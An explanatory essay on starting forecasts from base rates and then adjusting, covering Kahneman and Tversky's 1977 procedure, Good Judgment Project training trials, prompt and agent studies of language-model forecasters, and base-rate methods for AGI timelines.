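# Outside-in forecasting: start from the base rate, then adjust

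## How the method works and where it came from

Outside-in forecasting is a way of estimating a probability or a quantity. The forecaster starts with how often things of this kind happen, and only then adjusts for what is special about the case. The best-known illustration comes from *Superforecasting* (2015), by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. The task is to judge how likely a family called the Renzettis are to own a pet, given a description of them. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib (2015), Tetlock and Gardner advise setting the description aside at first and finding out what share of American households own a pet, which is about 62%. The forecaster then adjusts that figure up or down based on the details about the Renzettis.

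The 62% is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a group of similar cases. That group is called the reference class, and here it is American households. Someone who treats the Renzettis as one household among many takes the outside view, while someone who reasons from their children, their home and their allergies takes the inside view. The number an estimate starts from is called its anchor because the final answer tends to stay close to it.

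One family belongs to many reference classes. Shortform's *Outside-in Thinking*, a summary of the book's argument, gives a pet-ownership rate of 45% for Rhode Island, so the estimate for a Renzetti family living there would start 17 points lower. That starting estimate already accounts for where the family lives, so the forecaster should not lower it again for the same reason.

Forecasters grade such estimates with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the Renzettis have a pet, a forecast of 62% scores (1 − 0.62)² = 0.144. If they don't, it scores (0 − 0.62)² = 0.384. Over many households, 62% of them with pets, a forecaster who always says 62% averages 0.236, one who always says 50% averages 0.25, and one who always says 90% averages 0.314. Using the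 base rate alone is therefore only slightly better here than always saying 50%, but much better than always saying 90%.

Published scores are not always comparable, because two versions of the measure are in use. The Good Judgment Project, the team that Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led in the US intelligence community's forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015, used the original version. Kokotajlo (2019) explains in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that on yes-or-no questions this version is twice the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5. Each year the project called the top 2% of its volunteers "superforecasters".

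### The 1977 report

The idea is much older than the tournaments. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a technical report funded by the US Defense Department's research agency, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky divided a forecaster's information into two kinds. Singular information is evidence about the particular case, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information is knowledge of how outcomes spread across similar cases, such as how novels generally sell. Kahneman and Tversky thought that neglecting distributional information was perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction.

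Their main example was the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take or what it will cost. Scientists and writers with long experience of missed deadlines still set optimistic ones, and the bias often persists even when underestimates are penalized. This is partly because many things must all go right. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather is good. Each mishap is unlikely, but ten independent mishaps with a 5% chance each leave a 40% chance that at least one occurs. Planners who sense this and add some slack usually add too little, because they anchor on the original plan. Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking instead how long such projects usually take.

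In the 1970s, Kahneman and a group of teachers and students were writing a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, the members privately wrote down how long a finished draft would take, and their guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the group's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert, whose own guess had been in line with everyone else's, said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated this team slightly below average. The group carried on, and the book took eight more years, by which time the education ministry had lost interest.

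*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993), which also includes the story, traced over-optimistic forecasts to an inside view that anchors predictions on plans and scenarios. The story is a vivid illustration but weak evidence. In a later retelling, *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman called the accuracy of the outside-view forecast in this one case a fluke and based the argument on general grounds.

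The idea got a larger trial in public works, under the name reference-class forecasting. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) found that rail projects had cost an average of 44.7% more than forecast, and described how the British government began in 2004 to require budget uplifts based on past overruns. In the first recorded use, consultants added 57%, the uplift for an 80% chance of staying within budget, to the £255 million base cost of a proposed Edinburgh tram line. This gave £400 million, compared with the promoter's total of about £320 million.

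The 1977 report went further than a uniform uplift by setting out a five-step procedure for combining the record of a class of similar cases with an expert's opinion of the single case. It used forecasting a book's sales as a worked example.

1. Choose a reference class. It could be the same author's books, books on the same topic, or hard-cover novels in general. The widest class offers the best statistics but mixes unlike books, while the author's earlier books make the most natural comparison but may not span what could happen to this one.
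2. Estimate how outcomes are distributed in that class, both the average and the spread. Suppose the average is 4,000 copies.
3. Ask the expert for an intuitive estimate from the particulars of the case. Suppose it is 12,000.
4. Assess predictability, meaning the correlation between guesses of this sort and actual results. Without records, the expert can say how often they would correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts. If the answer is 80%, a rough index of predictability is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. It runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect foresight.
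5. Move the intuitive estimate toward the class average, so that only 0.6 of the original distance remains.

The corrected estimate is then

4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

The correction is needed because people tend to match their prediction to their impression. An editor who likes a manuscript better than 19 out of 20 others will predict sales in the top 5%. That would be right only if impressions correlated perfectly with sales. If there were no correlation, the best guess for every manuscript would be the same 4,000. Kahneman and Tversky offered a check for experts who think they have already corrected for this. The expert estimates what share of manuscripts would have impressed them more, and what share of books sell more than the predicted figure. If the two shares are about equal, the expert has not corrected the prediction.

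The same reasoning determines how uncertain a forecast should be. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range around a single forecast should be √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the whole class, where ρ is the predictability. That is 80% of the width when ρ is 0.6 and 92% when it is 0.4. At 0.4, an expert with a modest but real ability to tell good sellers from bad should therefore be almost as uncertain about one book as someone who knows only the category.

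### Adjusting a probability

For a yes-or-no event, the corresponding calculation uses odds. Suppose the event happens in 10% of similar cases, which is odds of 1 to 9. The forecaster then finds evidence that is three times as likely to appear if the event will happen as if it won't. Multiplying the first number by three gives odds of 3 to 9, which is 3 chances in 12, or 25%.

Counting cases shows that the answer is 25%, not 30%. Out of 1,000 similar cases, the event follows in 100 and does not follow in 900. If the evidence appears in 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, a ratio of three to one, it appears in 60 cases where the event follows and 180 where it does not. The event therefore follows in 60 of the 240 cases with the evidence, or 25%. A second piece of evidence of equal strength would raise the odds from 3:9 to 9:9, or 50%, provided it was new. Two newspaper stories based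 on the same leak count as one piece of evidence.

In Bayesian statistics, the 10% here is a prior, the probability a forecaster holds before seeing the next piece of evidence. Kahneman and Tversky warned against treating "distributional information" and "prior" as synonyms. Distributional information describes a class of cases, whereas a prior is defined by when the forecaster acquires it. If a forecaster studies a case for a month and then looks up the base rate, the base rate is distributional information but not a prior.

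Real forecasts are seldom this simple. *Superforecasting* describes how a forecaster named David Rogg estimated the chance that Islamist militants would carry out an attack in any of eight European countries before the end of March 2015. The question was posed that January, days after the attack on the *Charlie Hebdo* office in Paris. According to Shortform's retelling, Rogg counted six attacks in those countries over five years, or 1.2 a year. Because the rise of Islamic State had changed conditions, Rogg then used only the latest four years, which raised the rate to 1.5. Rogg raised it again to 1.8 because growing recruitment seemed to outweigh tighter security. That rate implied 0.34 attacks in the roughly ten weeks remaining, so Rogg forecast a 34% chance.

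Strictly, 0.34 is the expected number of attacks. If attacks occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.34), about 29%. Rogg also used the rise of Islamic State, an inside-view consideration, to choose the years for the reference class, so the base rate mixed the inside and outside views before any adjustment.

### Which number to start from

Kahneman and Tversky start with an intuitive guess and adjust it toward the class average, while Tetlock and Gardner start with the base rate and adjust it for the particulars of the case. Both methods give the same forecast if the adjustment is correct. For example, lowering an intuitive guess of 12,000 by 3,200 gives 8,800, as does raising a class average of 4,000 by 4,800. The same is true of odds, because multiplication gives the same product in any order.

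The routes lead to different estimates when people adjust too little. An estimate that began as a hunch stays too extreme, and one that began at the base rate stays too close to the average. Which error is worse depends on how good the hunch was. The table shows the book example, with a class average of 4,000 and a guess of 12,000, for a forecaster who makes only half the required adjustment.

| | Predictability 0.6 | Predictability 0.2 |
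|---|---|---|
| Correct estimate | 8,800 | 5,600 |
| Start from the guess, move halfway | 10,400 | 8,800 |
| Start from the average, move halfway | 6,400 | 4,800 |

At a predictability of 0.2, a forecaster who starts from the average misses by 800 copies, and one who starts from the guess misses by 3,200. At 0.6, starting from the guess is better, with a miss of 1,600 copies compared with 2,400. If people's adjustments fall short by the same fraction from either starting point, the two errors are equal at 0.5. Starting from the average therefore helps people whose first impressions predict poorly. Kahneman and Tversky thought this was common, since people often make extreme predictions from information they know to be unreliable.

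Tetlock and Gardner argue for starting with the base rate because people typically adjust too little from whatever number they start with. *Key Points*, a set of notes on their book, quotes them as saying that "a bad anchor can easily produce a bad estimate". Even a meaningless number can skew an estimate. The essay *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes a classic experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 45% among those who saw the wheel stop at 65, and 25% among those who saw it stop at 10. A first impression of the Renzettis may be hardly better founded than the wheel's number, while a base rate is at least drawn from things that happened. Warren Hatch, chief executive of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, gave the same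 reason in a talk. He said "you want to anchor in the best possible place", according to the Association for Financial Professionals' *Finance Professionals Can Use These 5 Steps to Become Superforecasters*.

*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) ranks anchoring among the best-established effects in psychology, although its causes remain in dispute. The rule that forecasters should start from the base rate is an inference from this effect. It assumes that the base rate is the better anchor, and it leaves open how much a forecaster who starts there will underuse good evidence about the case. Shortform illustrates the argument with invented figures: one forecaster starts at 10% and rises only to 15% on learning that the base rate is 45%, while another starts at 45% and comes down to 30%.

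The two schools also differ less than they appear to. In the five-step procedure, too, the expert gives the class average before making an intuitive estimate. Kahneman and Tversky calculated the adjustment so that it would not be too small, although they let the expert keep the original guess or choose a value between it and the calculated one. By the time of the later retelling, Kahneman had adopted the other school's approach, writing that the baseline prediction "should be the anchor for further adjustments".

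### What the procedure cannot do

Kahneman and Tversky offered their method as a suggestion for better practice. They had used it enough to think it workable, but no one had evaluated it systematically. More than thirty years later, the Good Judgment Project ran experiments in which it gave some forecasters training that covered reference classes and base rates.

Kahneman and Tversky also accepted that some problems come with little or no distributional information, such as predicting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of an effective cure for leukemia. Changing the units sometimes helps. The costs of developing two unrelated products are hard to compare, but the percentages by which such projects exceed their budgets may be similar. A forecaster can also sometimes use a wider reference class. To predict England's share of a future market in urban transport systems,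 Kahneman and Tversky proposed looking at its present share across many advanced technologies and adjusting for the long-term trend.

Tetlock and Gardner extend the idea to a question with no record of comparable cases. The question, from a forecasting tournament, was whether investigators would find polonium in the exhumed body of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader. In a passage quoted in Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It*, they reason that the chance must be at least 20%, or no court would have allowed the exhumation, and at most 80%, or the evidence would have come out before the burial. They take the midpoint, 50%, as the outside view. This may be a sensible starting point, but it doesn't come from counting cases, which is the one advantage a base rate has over a hunch. Many questions about AI also lack comparable cases to count.

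The remaining objection is that, even with good data, estimates that shrink toward an average rarely predict an exceptional outcome, and hardly ever predict one beyond anything seen before. Kahneman and Tversky agreed, but replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly predicting many others. Suppose 50 of 1,000 manuscripts will become best-sellers, and an editor bets on 50. An editor with real but limited skill might pick 15 of the best-sellers, compared with two or three by chance, but the other 35 bets would fail.

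That reply is convincing when a false alarm does about as much harm as a miss. Kahneman and Tversky said only that the bias toward extreme predictions is harmful "in most situations", and they thought that when a decision depends on extreme outcomes, the range around the estimate could matter more than the estimate itself. A publisher can plan on 8,800 copies and still ask what share of such books sell 30,000, and whether the printer could supply that many.

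## What experiments and written reasoning show

The main experimental evidence on teaching people to use base rates comes from the Good Judgment Project. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomized trial that ran through all four of the project's tournaments. Each year the project gave some volunteers up to an hour of training and others none, then asked 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. Volunteers chose which questions to answer, and the analysis covers those who attempted more than 30 in a year.

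One of the lessons was finding a reference class, which Chang and colleagues illustrate with the US intelligence judgment, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq very probably had programs for weapons of mass destruction. About 13% of the world's countries (26 of 194) and 17% of those in the Middle East (3 of 18) possessed such weapons. Moving from 17% to 90% requires evidence that is 45 times as likely to appear if the weapons exist as if they don't. A base rate can't settle such a case, and Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the 1980s might justify a narrower class with a higher rate. But Chang and colleagues found no record that the analysts had considered the gap between the base rate and their judgment.

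### The training trial

Trained forecasters did better in every year. The scores below use the original Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 2. The number of forecasters is in parentheses after each score.

| Year | Training | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (119) | 10% |
| 1 | Scenario | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (113) | 11% |
| 2 | Both combined | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% |
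| 3 | Combined, plus politics | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% |
| 4 | As in year 3 | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% |

The paper's text assigns the year 4 averages to the wrong groups, which would mean that training made performance worse. Its table shows that the trained group did better, which matches the reported 7% improvement.

These effects are large for an hour of training, and they lasted. In each year, trained forecasters were more accurate at both the start and the end of the tournament. It is much less clear that base rates caused the improvement. The year 1 probability module covered reference classes along with averaging several estimates, using statistical models, reading historical trends and watching for common biases. The scenario module, which resembled the training that intelligence agencies already gave their analysts, covered questioning assumptions, identifying the main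 causes and thinking through the best and worst cases. Most of that is inside-view reasoning, and the module was not built around base rates, yet it improved scores by as much as the probability module did.

Both modules warned against biases and taught people to handle probabilities consistently, and this shared content may explain the effect of both. The control group had no training, so spending an hour thinking about forecasting may also have helped. The project merged the modules from year 2, and in year 3 it added advice on political reasoning, such as identifying the powerful players and what they want. The later results therefore reflect a package in which using reference classes is one of up to ten principles.

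Trained volunteers also revised their forecasts more often, making 4.27 forecasts per question in year 3, compared with 1.90 in the control group. The project averaged each forecaster's score over all the days a question was open, which rewards prompt updating. In years 1 and 3, the extra forecasts accounted for a small part of the benefit, according to a statistical analysis. Dropout may also have contributed. If the year 1 groups started out equal in size, more trained than untrained volunteers failed to reach 30 questions, and those who persisted may have been the more diligent ones.

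### How the training helped

After the first two tournaments, Mellers and colleagues (2014) reported that training improved both calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen, and resolution is how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), a later analysis of the same project, explains more about how training led to these improvements by dividing what determines a forecaster's accuracy into bias, information and noise.

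In one example, forecasters play a game in which they estimate the chance that two tosses of a fair coin both come up heads. The base rate is 25%. A forecaster who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time shows bias, answering 36% in every round, which is too high. A forecaster who sees the first toss has information and answers 50% after heads and 0% after tails. This variation is useful because it follows the outcome. A third forecaster sees a toss of an unrelated coin and mistakes it for the first toss. These answers also vary between 0% and 50%, but the variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

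Satopää and colleagues applied this model to 191 yes-or-no questions from the tournaments, using forecasts made 30 days before each question closed. For people working alone, the noise reduction from training lowered the Brier score by 6.2%. Less bias lowered it by another 0.8%, and better information contributed nothing. For people working in teams, training also helped mainly by reducing noise.

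The project had instead intended the training to reduce biases, including the neglect of base rates. Satopää and colleagues arranged every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, and change occurred on about 19% of them. Their estimates imply that forecasters gave change an average chance of about 38% without training and about 37% after an hour of training that included advice on base rates, both about twice the actual rate.

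Base rates may still have helped. The model counts overconfidence as noise, because random error pushes forecasts toward 0% and 100%, so someone who starts from a base rate and therefore makes fewer extreme guesses would appear less noisy. Kahneman and Tversky wanted the same improvement from moving an intuitive estimate toward the class average. Satopää and colleagues suggest that base rates steadied the forecasts in this way, although they warn that they came up with this explanation in hindsight. They also suggest an explanation unrelated to reference classes, that training may have taught people to turn phrases such as "very likely" into numbers more consistently, for instance by showing that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 90% only 9 to 1.

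### What forecasters wrote

In year 4, the project gathered more direct evidence on reference classes by asking trained forecasters to tick the principles they had used in explaining each forecast. They submitted 6,714 explanations and ticked reference classes on 580 of them. Chang and colleagues then compared the forecasts' scores, adjusted for question difficulty, where lower is better. Forecasts with the reference-class box ticked averaged 0.17, compared with 0.37 for those with no box ticked. Reference classes were the only one of the ten principles with a statistically significant link to better scores.

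Two others, considering other perspectives and holding post-mortems (reviewing past forecasts for lessons), were significantly linked to worse scores. Chang and colleagues point out that people usually hold post-mortems after a forecast has gone badly, so the poor scores are probably weak evidence about whether the habit helps. The link between reference classes and better scores calls for the same caution, because careful forecasters may be more likely to look for a reference class and may have scored well without it. The analysis also treated every explanation as independent, although many came from the same people, which makes the link look more certain than it is.

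People's reports of their own reasoning are unreliable. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues therefore examined what forecasters had written. In one example, from a 2019 tournament, forecasters predicted whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September. One wrote that when Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, is ignored, "he goes to great lengths to get the attention of everyone". Another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017.

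The first forecaster took the inside view. The second began to take the outside view, but gave a date without working out a base rate from it. About five periods as long as the one in the question had passed since the start of 2018 without such a launch, which suggests a low probability. Including 2017 would give a higher one. Many rationales mix the two views. A third forecaster, for example, argued that North Korea might feel forgotten while President Trump dealt with other crises, and then also cited the 2017 tests.

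Karvetski and colleagues trained a text classifier to find reference classes in tens of thousands of rationales, using 200 examples, half of which contained a reference class. The classifier relies on words about time and quantity, such as "year", "average" and "highest", and gives each rationale a score from 0 to 1. Its scores had a 0.52 correlation with human ratings. The scores don't show whether the forecaster started from the base rate or added it at the end, or whether the reference class was a good one.

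In the 2019 tournament, the classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.18 with accuracy across 485 forecasters recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the Good Judgment Project's data, the correlation was 0.32 across 1,948 forecaster-years, with each person counted once per year of participation. Squaring these correlations, the score is associated with about 3% of the variation in accuracy in the tournament and 10% in the Good Judgment Project.

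The boxes forecasters ticked were a poor guide to what they wrote. In year 4, the correlation between the boxes and the classifier's scores was only 0.29. The classifier's scores also predicted accuracy better than the boxes did (0.33 compared with 0.15). Some forecasters may have misreported their reasoning, and the classifier may also have been detecting a general habit of citing figures and dates.

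Length could explain some of the link between reference classes and accuracy, because longer rationales scored much higher on reference classes and their writers were somewhat more accurate. But in both datasets, reference classes predicted accuracy significantly better than word count alone. The larger correlation, 0.32, pools people who worked alone without training with trained people, teams and superforecasters. Training and teamwork raised accuracy and also changed how people wrote, so some of that correlation may reflect which group a person was in. The 2019 forecasters had no such groups, so their correlation of 0.18 doesn't have this problem. How far a rationale weighed opposing arguments also correlated with accuracy in 2019, at 0.20, slightly more than reference classes did.

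Karvetski and colleagues found that superforecasters cited reference classes only slightly more than other trained forecasters did, which suggests that citing them is not the main source of accuracy. With length held constant, being a superforecaster raised the score for citing reference classes by 0.02, about as much as training or teamwork did. Reference classes helped a statistical model distinguish trained from untrained individuals. They helped much less in distinguishing superforecasters from trained teams, and not at all when the project had judged those teams on how well their explanations followed its guidelines.

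Superforecasters mentioned base rates only slightly more often than ordinary trained teams did, but the two groups' forecasts differed much more. On 140 questions where change occurred about 20% of the time, estimates by Satopää and colleagues imply that superforecasters gave change an average chance of about 21% and the ordinary teams about 31%. If base rates explain part of that gap, superforecasters must have chosen and used them better.

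### Instructing a language model

None of these studies isolates the effect of telling forecasters to start from a base rate. This is easier to isolate with a language model, because a researcher can change one instruction and keep everything else the same. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The models answered 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters on which leading models still trailed groups of experienced people at the time. All the questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended.

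The control prompt asked only for a probability. The "Base Rate First" prompt added a question about how often similar events had happened in the past, to be answered before considering the details. It then gave the instruction "Using this base rate as your starting point, adjust your probability estimate". This is very close to Tetlock and Gardner's procedure.

The addition lowered the average Brier score by 0.011 in the main analysis, which was not statistically significant, and by 0.016 in a simpler one, which was. The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23 on the scale from 0 to 1, so the improvement was roughly 5% to 7%, near the low end of the improvement people got from training. The main analysis is more trustworthy because it accounts for forecasts on the same question, or by the same model, tending to be right or wrong together. The simpler one treats all forecasts as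 independent, which makes a chance difference look more reliable.

Even the favorable result provides little evidence about order, because the control prompt did not mention base rates. The improvement could come from considering a base rate at all, rather than from considering it first. A prompt that asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur did slightly better, with improvements of 0.014 and 0.019, although it did not tell the model to start with that number. A fairer test of order would give two groups the same base rate, one before the details of the case and the other after.

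The gain did not reappear in a second study, which used the same questions and added two models built to reason at length, o1 and o1-mini. This time, Schoenegger and colleagues tested "Base Rate First" only in combination with other instructions. It made no difference when combined with a request to reason step by step. When combined with the question about 100 similar cases, it improved scores by 0.004, which could easily be chance. No prompt in this study produced a significant improvement after correction for the number of prompts tested.

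Some instructions made forecasts worse. In the first study, a prompt that encouraged Bayesian reasoning worsened scores by 0.030. It also made forecasts more extreme, at an average of 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 under the control prompt. In the second study, a prompt written by experienced human forecasters that called for a series of odds worsened scores by 0.023. The models had no search tool or fresh evidence in these tests, and the call for a calculation may have led them to put numbers on considerations that were barely informative.

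### Forecasting agents

Those models are long out of date, and AI forecasters now usually work as agents that search for news and run code before answering. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replays past events from the prediction market Polymarket, showing agents only the news available on each date. Search and computing tools improved the scores of all 12 models tested, but every model still trailed the market. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same environment to train the model GLM-4.5-Air, which lowered its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores include questions with several possible answers and use a wider scale. Both papers list estimating base rates among the uses of the agent's code tool, but neither measures how much this contributes.

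A third system, AuditForecast, computes the starting probability in a separate step (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026, *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*). Its agent first chooses a quantitative model suited to the question, looks up the model's inputs and computes a base probability. It then searches for relevant facts that the model leaves out, discards any that the base probability already reflects, and merges those that share a cause. Finally, it gives each remaining fact a multiplier and applies the multipliers to the odds, as in the adjustment calculation described earlier.

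On Polymarket questions that resolved in April and May 2026, GPT-5.4 had a Brier score of 0.123 with this procedure, compared with 0.134 for an agent that searched, weighed the evidence in prose and then named a probability (lower is better). The market's prices scored 0.149. On Kalshi, another prediction market, the procedure lowered the score from 0.103 to 0.087. These results are for the whole procedure, so they do not show how much the base probability contributed.

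On 369 questions about whether a value would pass some threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098 and the full procedure scored 0.094, so most of the accuracy was there before any adjustment. In a smaller test, Cao and colleagues had one version of the agent choose its model before searching widely and another search first. The base probability scored 0.080 in the first version and 0.088 in the second, though the second also ran about twice as many searches. This is the most direct evidence here that the order matters, but it covers only 37 events and concerns the accuracy of the base probability, not of the final forecast.

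The starting number also isn't always a base rate in Kahneman and Tversky's sense. For questions about stock prices, 92% of the forecasts used a formula that assumes a certain spread of future prices. In some forecasts, that spread came from the stock's past movements, which are a record of similar cases, and in others from option prices, which reflect what traders expect. AuditForecast is therefore better evidence for starting from an explicit calculation than for starting from how often an outcome occurs in a reference class.

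Cao and colleagues also checked the agent's adjustments on the stock questions. They had a second language model reconstruct what happened after each forecast and judge the agent's multipliers against it. The second model rated 73% of the multipliers correct in direction and 66% about right in size. When the size was wrong, the agent had overstated a factor much more often than it had understated one. Tetlock and Gardner recommend starting with the base rate because people adjust too little from their first number, but this agent more often adjusted too much.

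## Choosing a base rate for questions about AI

Many questions about AI concern events that have never happened, so forecasters can't look up a frequency as they can for pet ownership. They have to decide what the event resembles, and reasonable choices can give very different base rates.

One example is the question of whether AI will reach human level within ten years. A common tool for events that have not yet occurred is Laplace's rule of succession, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and assumes at the outset that every value of that chance is equally likely. This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n years without success, the record holds one success in n + 2 observations, so the chance of success next year is 1/(n + 2). The chance of failure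 in every one of the next m years is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

because everything in between cancels. The chance of success within m years is therefore m/(n + m + 1).

Researchers usually date the field of AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Counting from then gives 70 years without human-level AI, and the chance of reaching it in the next ten is 10/81, or about 12%. A forecaster could also count from 2012, when a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin and the current wave of deep learning began. That leaves only 14 years of failure, and the chance becomes 10/25, or 40%. The example only illustrates how much the answer depends on the starting year, and neither number is a forecast.

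### A lower starting probability

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is the most developed attempt to do better. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly updates on how much research and computing went into AI and whether AGI existed yet. Davidson then tries to work out what that person should have believed in 2021.

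For someone forecasting in 1956, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten. These estimates are too high, because anyone at the time could have known that ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary choice to count each year as one trial. It would be 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

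Davidson keeps the structure of the rule but replaces the initial 50% with a much lower "first-trial probability", written 1/γ. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(γ + n/α),

where α is the number of imaginary successes. A smaller α makes each failure lower the estimate more. Laplace's rule is the special case in which γ is 2 and α is 1. If α stays at 1, the chance of success within the next m years is m/(γ + n + m − 1). With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 64 years of failure by 2020, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%.

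The table applies the same formula to the ten-year example.

| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

If the first-trial probability is low, the starting year has little effect on the forecast, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from 14 years of failure, or even from 70. The forecast then depends mostly on the first-trial probability, which reference classes can help estimate.

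Davidson uses four reference classes and considers the most relevant to be ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. Eleven past successes took a median of 75 years, but that list leaves out the failures. Allowing for them, Davidson gives a field like AI a 25% chance of succeeding within a century, or about 1/300 per year. A more optimistic reading gives 1/50. Developments that transformed work and society have been so rare that they suggest an annual probability below 1/130. The many other technologies that scientists are now pursuing suggest an upper limit of about 1/100, because a higher probability for each would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs.

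The remaining class is notable mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians have resolved about 1 in 170 per year. This class has the best data of the four, but Davidson considers it the least informative because proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI. The most relevant class has only a short, selective list of cases. Davidson settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300, and calls all four arguments fairly weak.

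Trials can also be defined by research or computing power instead of calendar years. If each 1% increase in the total research ever done on AI counts as a trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. With trials based on computing power, it rises to 15%. Both inputs were growing quickly, so the coming years would contain many more trials than earlier ones. Davidson combined the three versions, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and got a central estimate of 8%. Other choices that Davidson found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

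In 2022 the research group Epoch AI published *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to this work. One commenter objected that a "first trial" for AGI has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. Davidson's partial answer is that nobody needs to take the trials literally. When α is 1, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to even odds, as of 1956, that AGI would take no more than 299 years. This gives the number a clear meaning, but choosing it is still a judgment about a single unprecedented project. Davidson also proposed testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but left that for future work.

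The 8% was meant as a starting point. AGI had not arrived by 2025, which lowers the estimate for 2036 to 4.6%. That figure leaves out everything AI systems have achieved, which many people would consider the most important evidence. Davidson suggests adjusting for it separately. Surveys of experts and a model of the computing power needed for advanced AI both pointed to higher probabilities, while economic trends could point either way. The wide gap between AGI and the systems of 2021 was a reason to lower the probability for the few years after that. This adjustment has to shrink as AI improves, so a forecaster today cannot simply copy it.

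### Questions with a usable record

Forecasting sites such as Metaculus also host much narrower questions about AI, and some of these, such as whether a legislature will pass an AI bill, have similar past cases to count. Experienced forecasters often start from the share of past bills that cleared each committee and vote. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 20% of similar bills leave committee, half of those pass the first chamber, and 60% of those pass the second. The base rate is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 6%. Each share must be calculated only from bills that survived the previous stage. The forecaster can then adjust for this bill's sponsors and opponents.

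The gaps between a company's earlier model releases are a short but relevant record for forecasting its next release. An announcement of the date can make that record unnecessary. As Davidson notes, there is no point in working out a prior for the next iPhone's release if the date is already public.

Past scores are usually available for a question about a benchmark, a standard test of AI systems. If no earlier system has passed the threshold, counting past successes is useless, but the rate of improvement may be informative. Davidson recommends measuring that rate when progress toward a goal is visible, as it was for the number of transistors on a chip. With this method, called trend extrapolation, the forecaster judges whether the trend will last instead of which past events are similar. The forecaster can still take an outside view by checking how often similar trends have continued for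 as long as the forecast requires.

None of this helps much with a question about whether AI will cause a global catastrophe, because there is no record of earlier AI catastrophes and no agreed measure of progress toward one.

### Reference class tennis

When a case fits many classes, a forecaster can pick the one that gives the desired answer. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, called the resulting exchanges "reference class tennis". The dispute was over whether AI might improve itself and quickly transform the world. One participant grouped this idea with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, all of which had supposedly been wrong. The economist Robin Hanson compared it to the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which had sped up growth, and projected an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky offered a third class,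 the origin of life and the beginning of human design, where expecting things to go on as before would have been a terrible mistake.

Each reference class fits one possible future, so whatever happens, someone can say afterward that the matching class was the right one. Yudkowsky therefore preferred to reason about causes and accept vague predictions.

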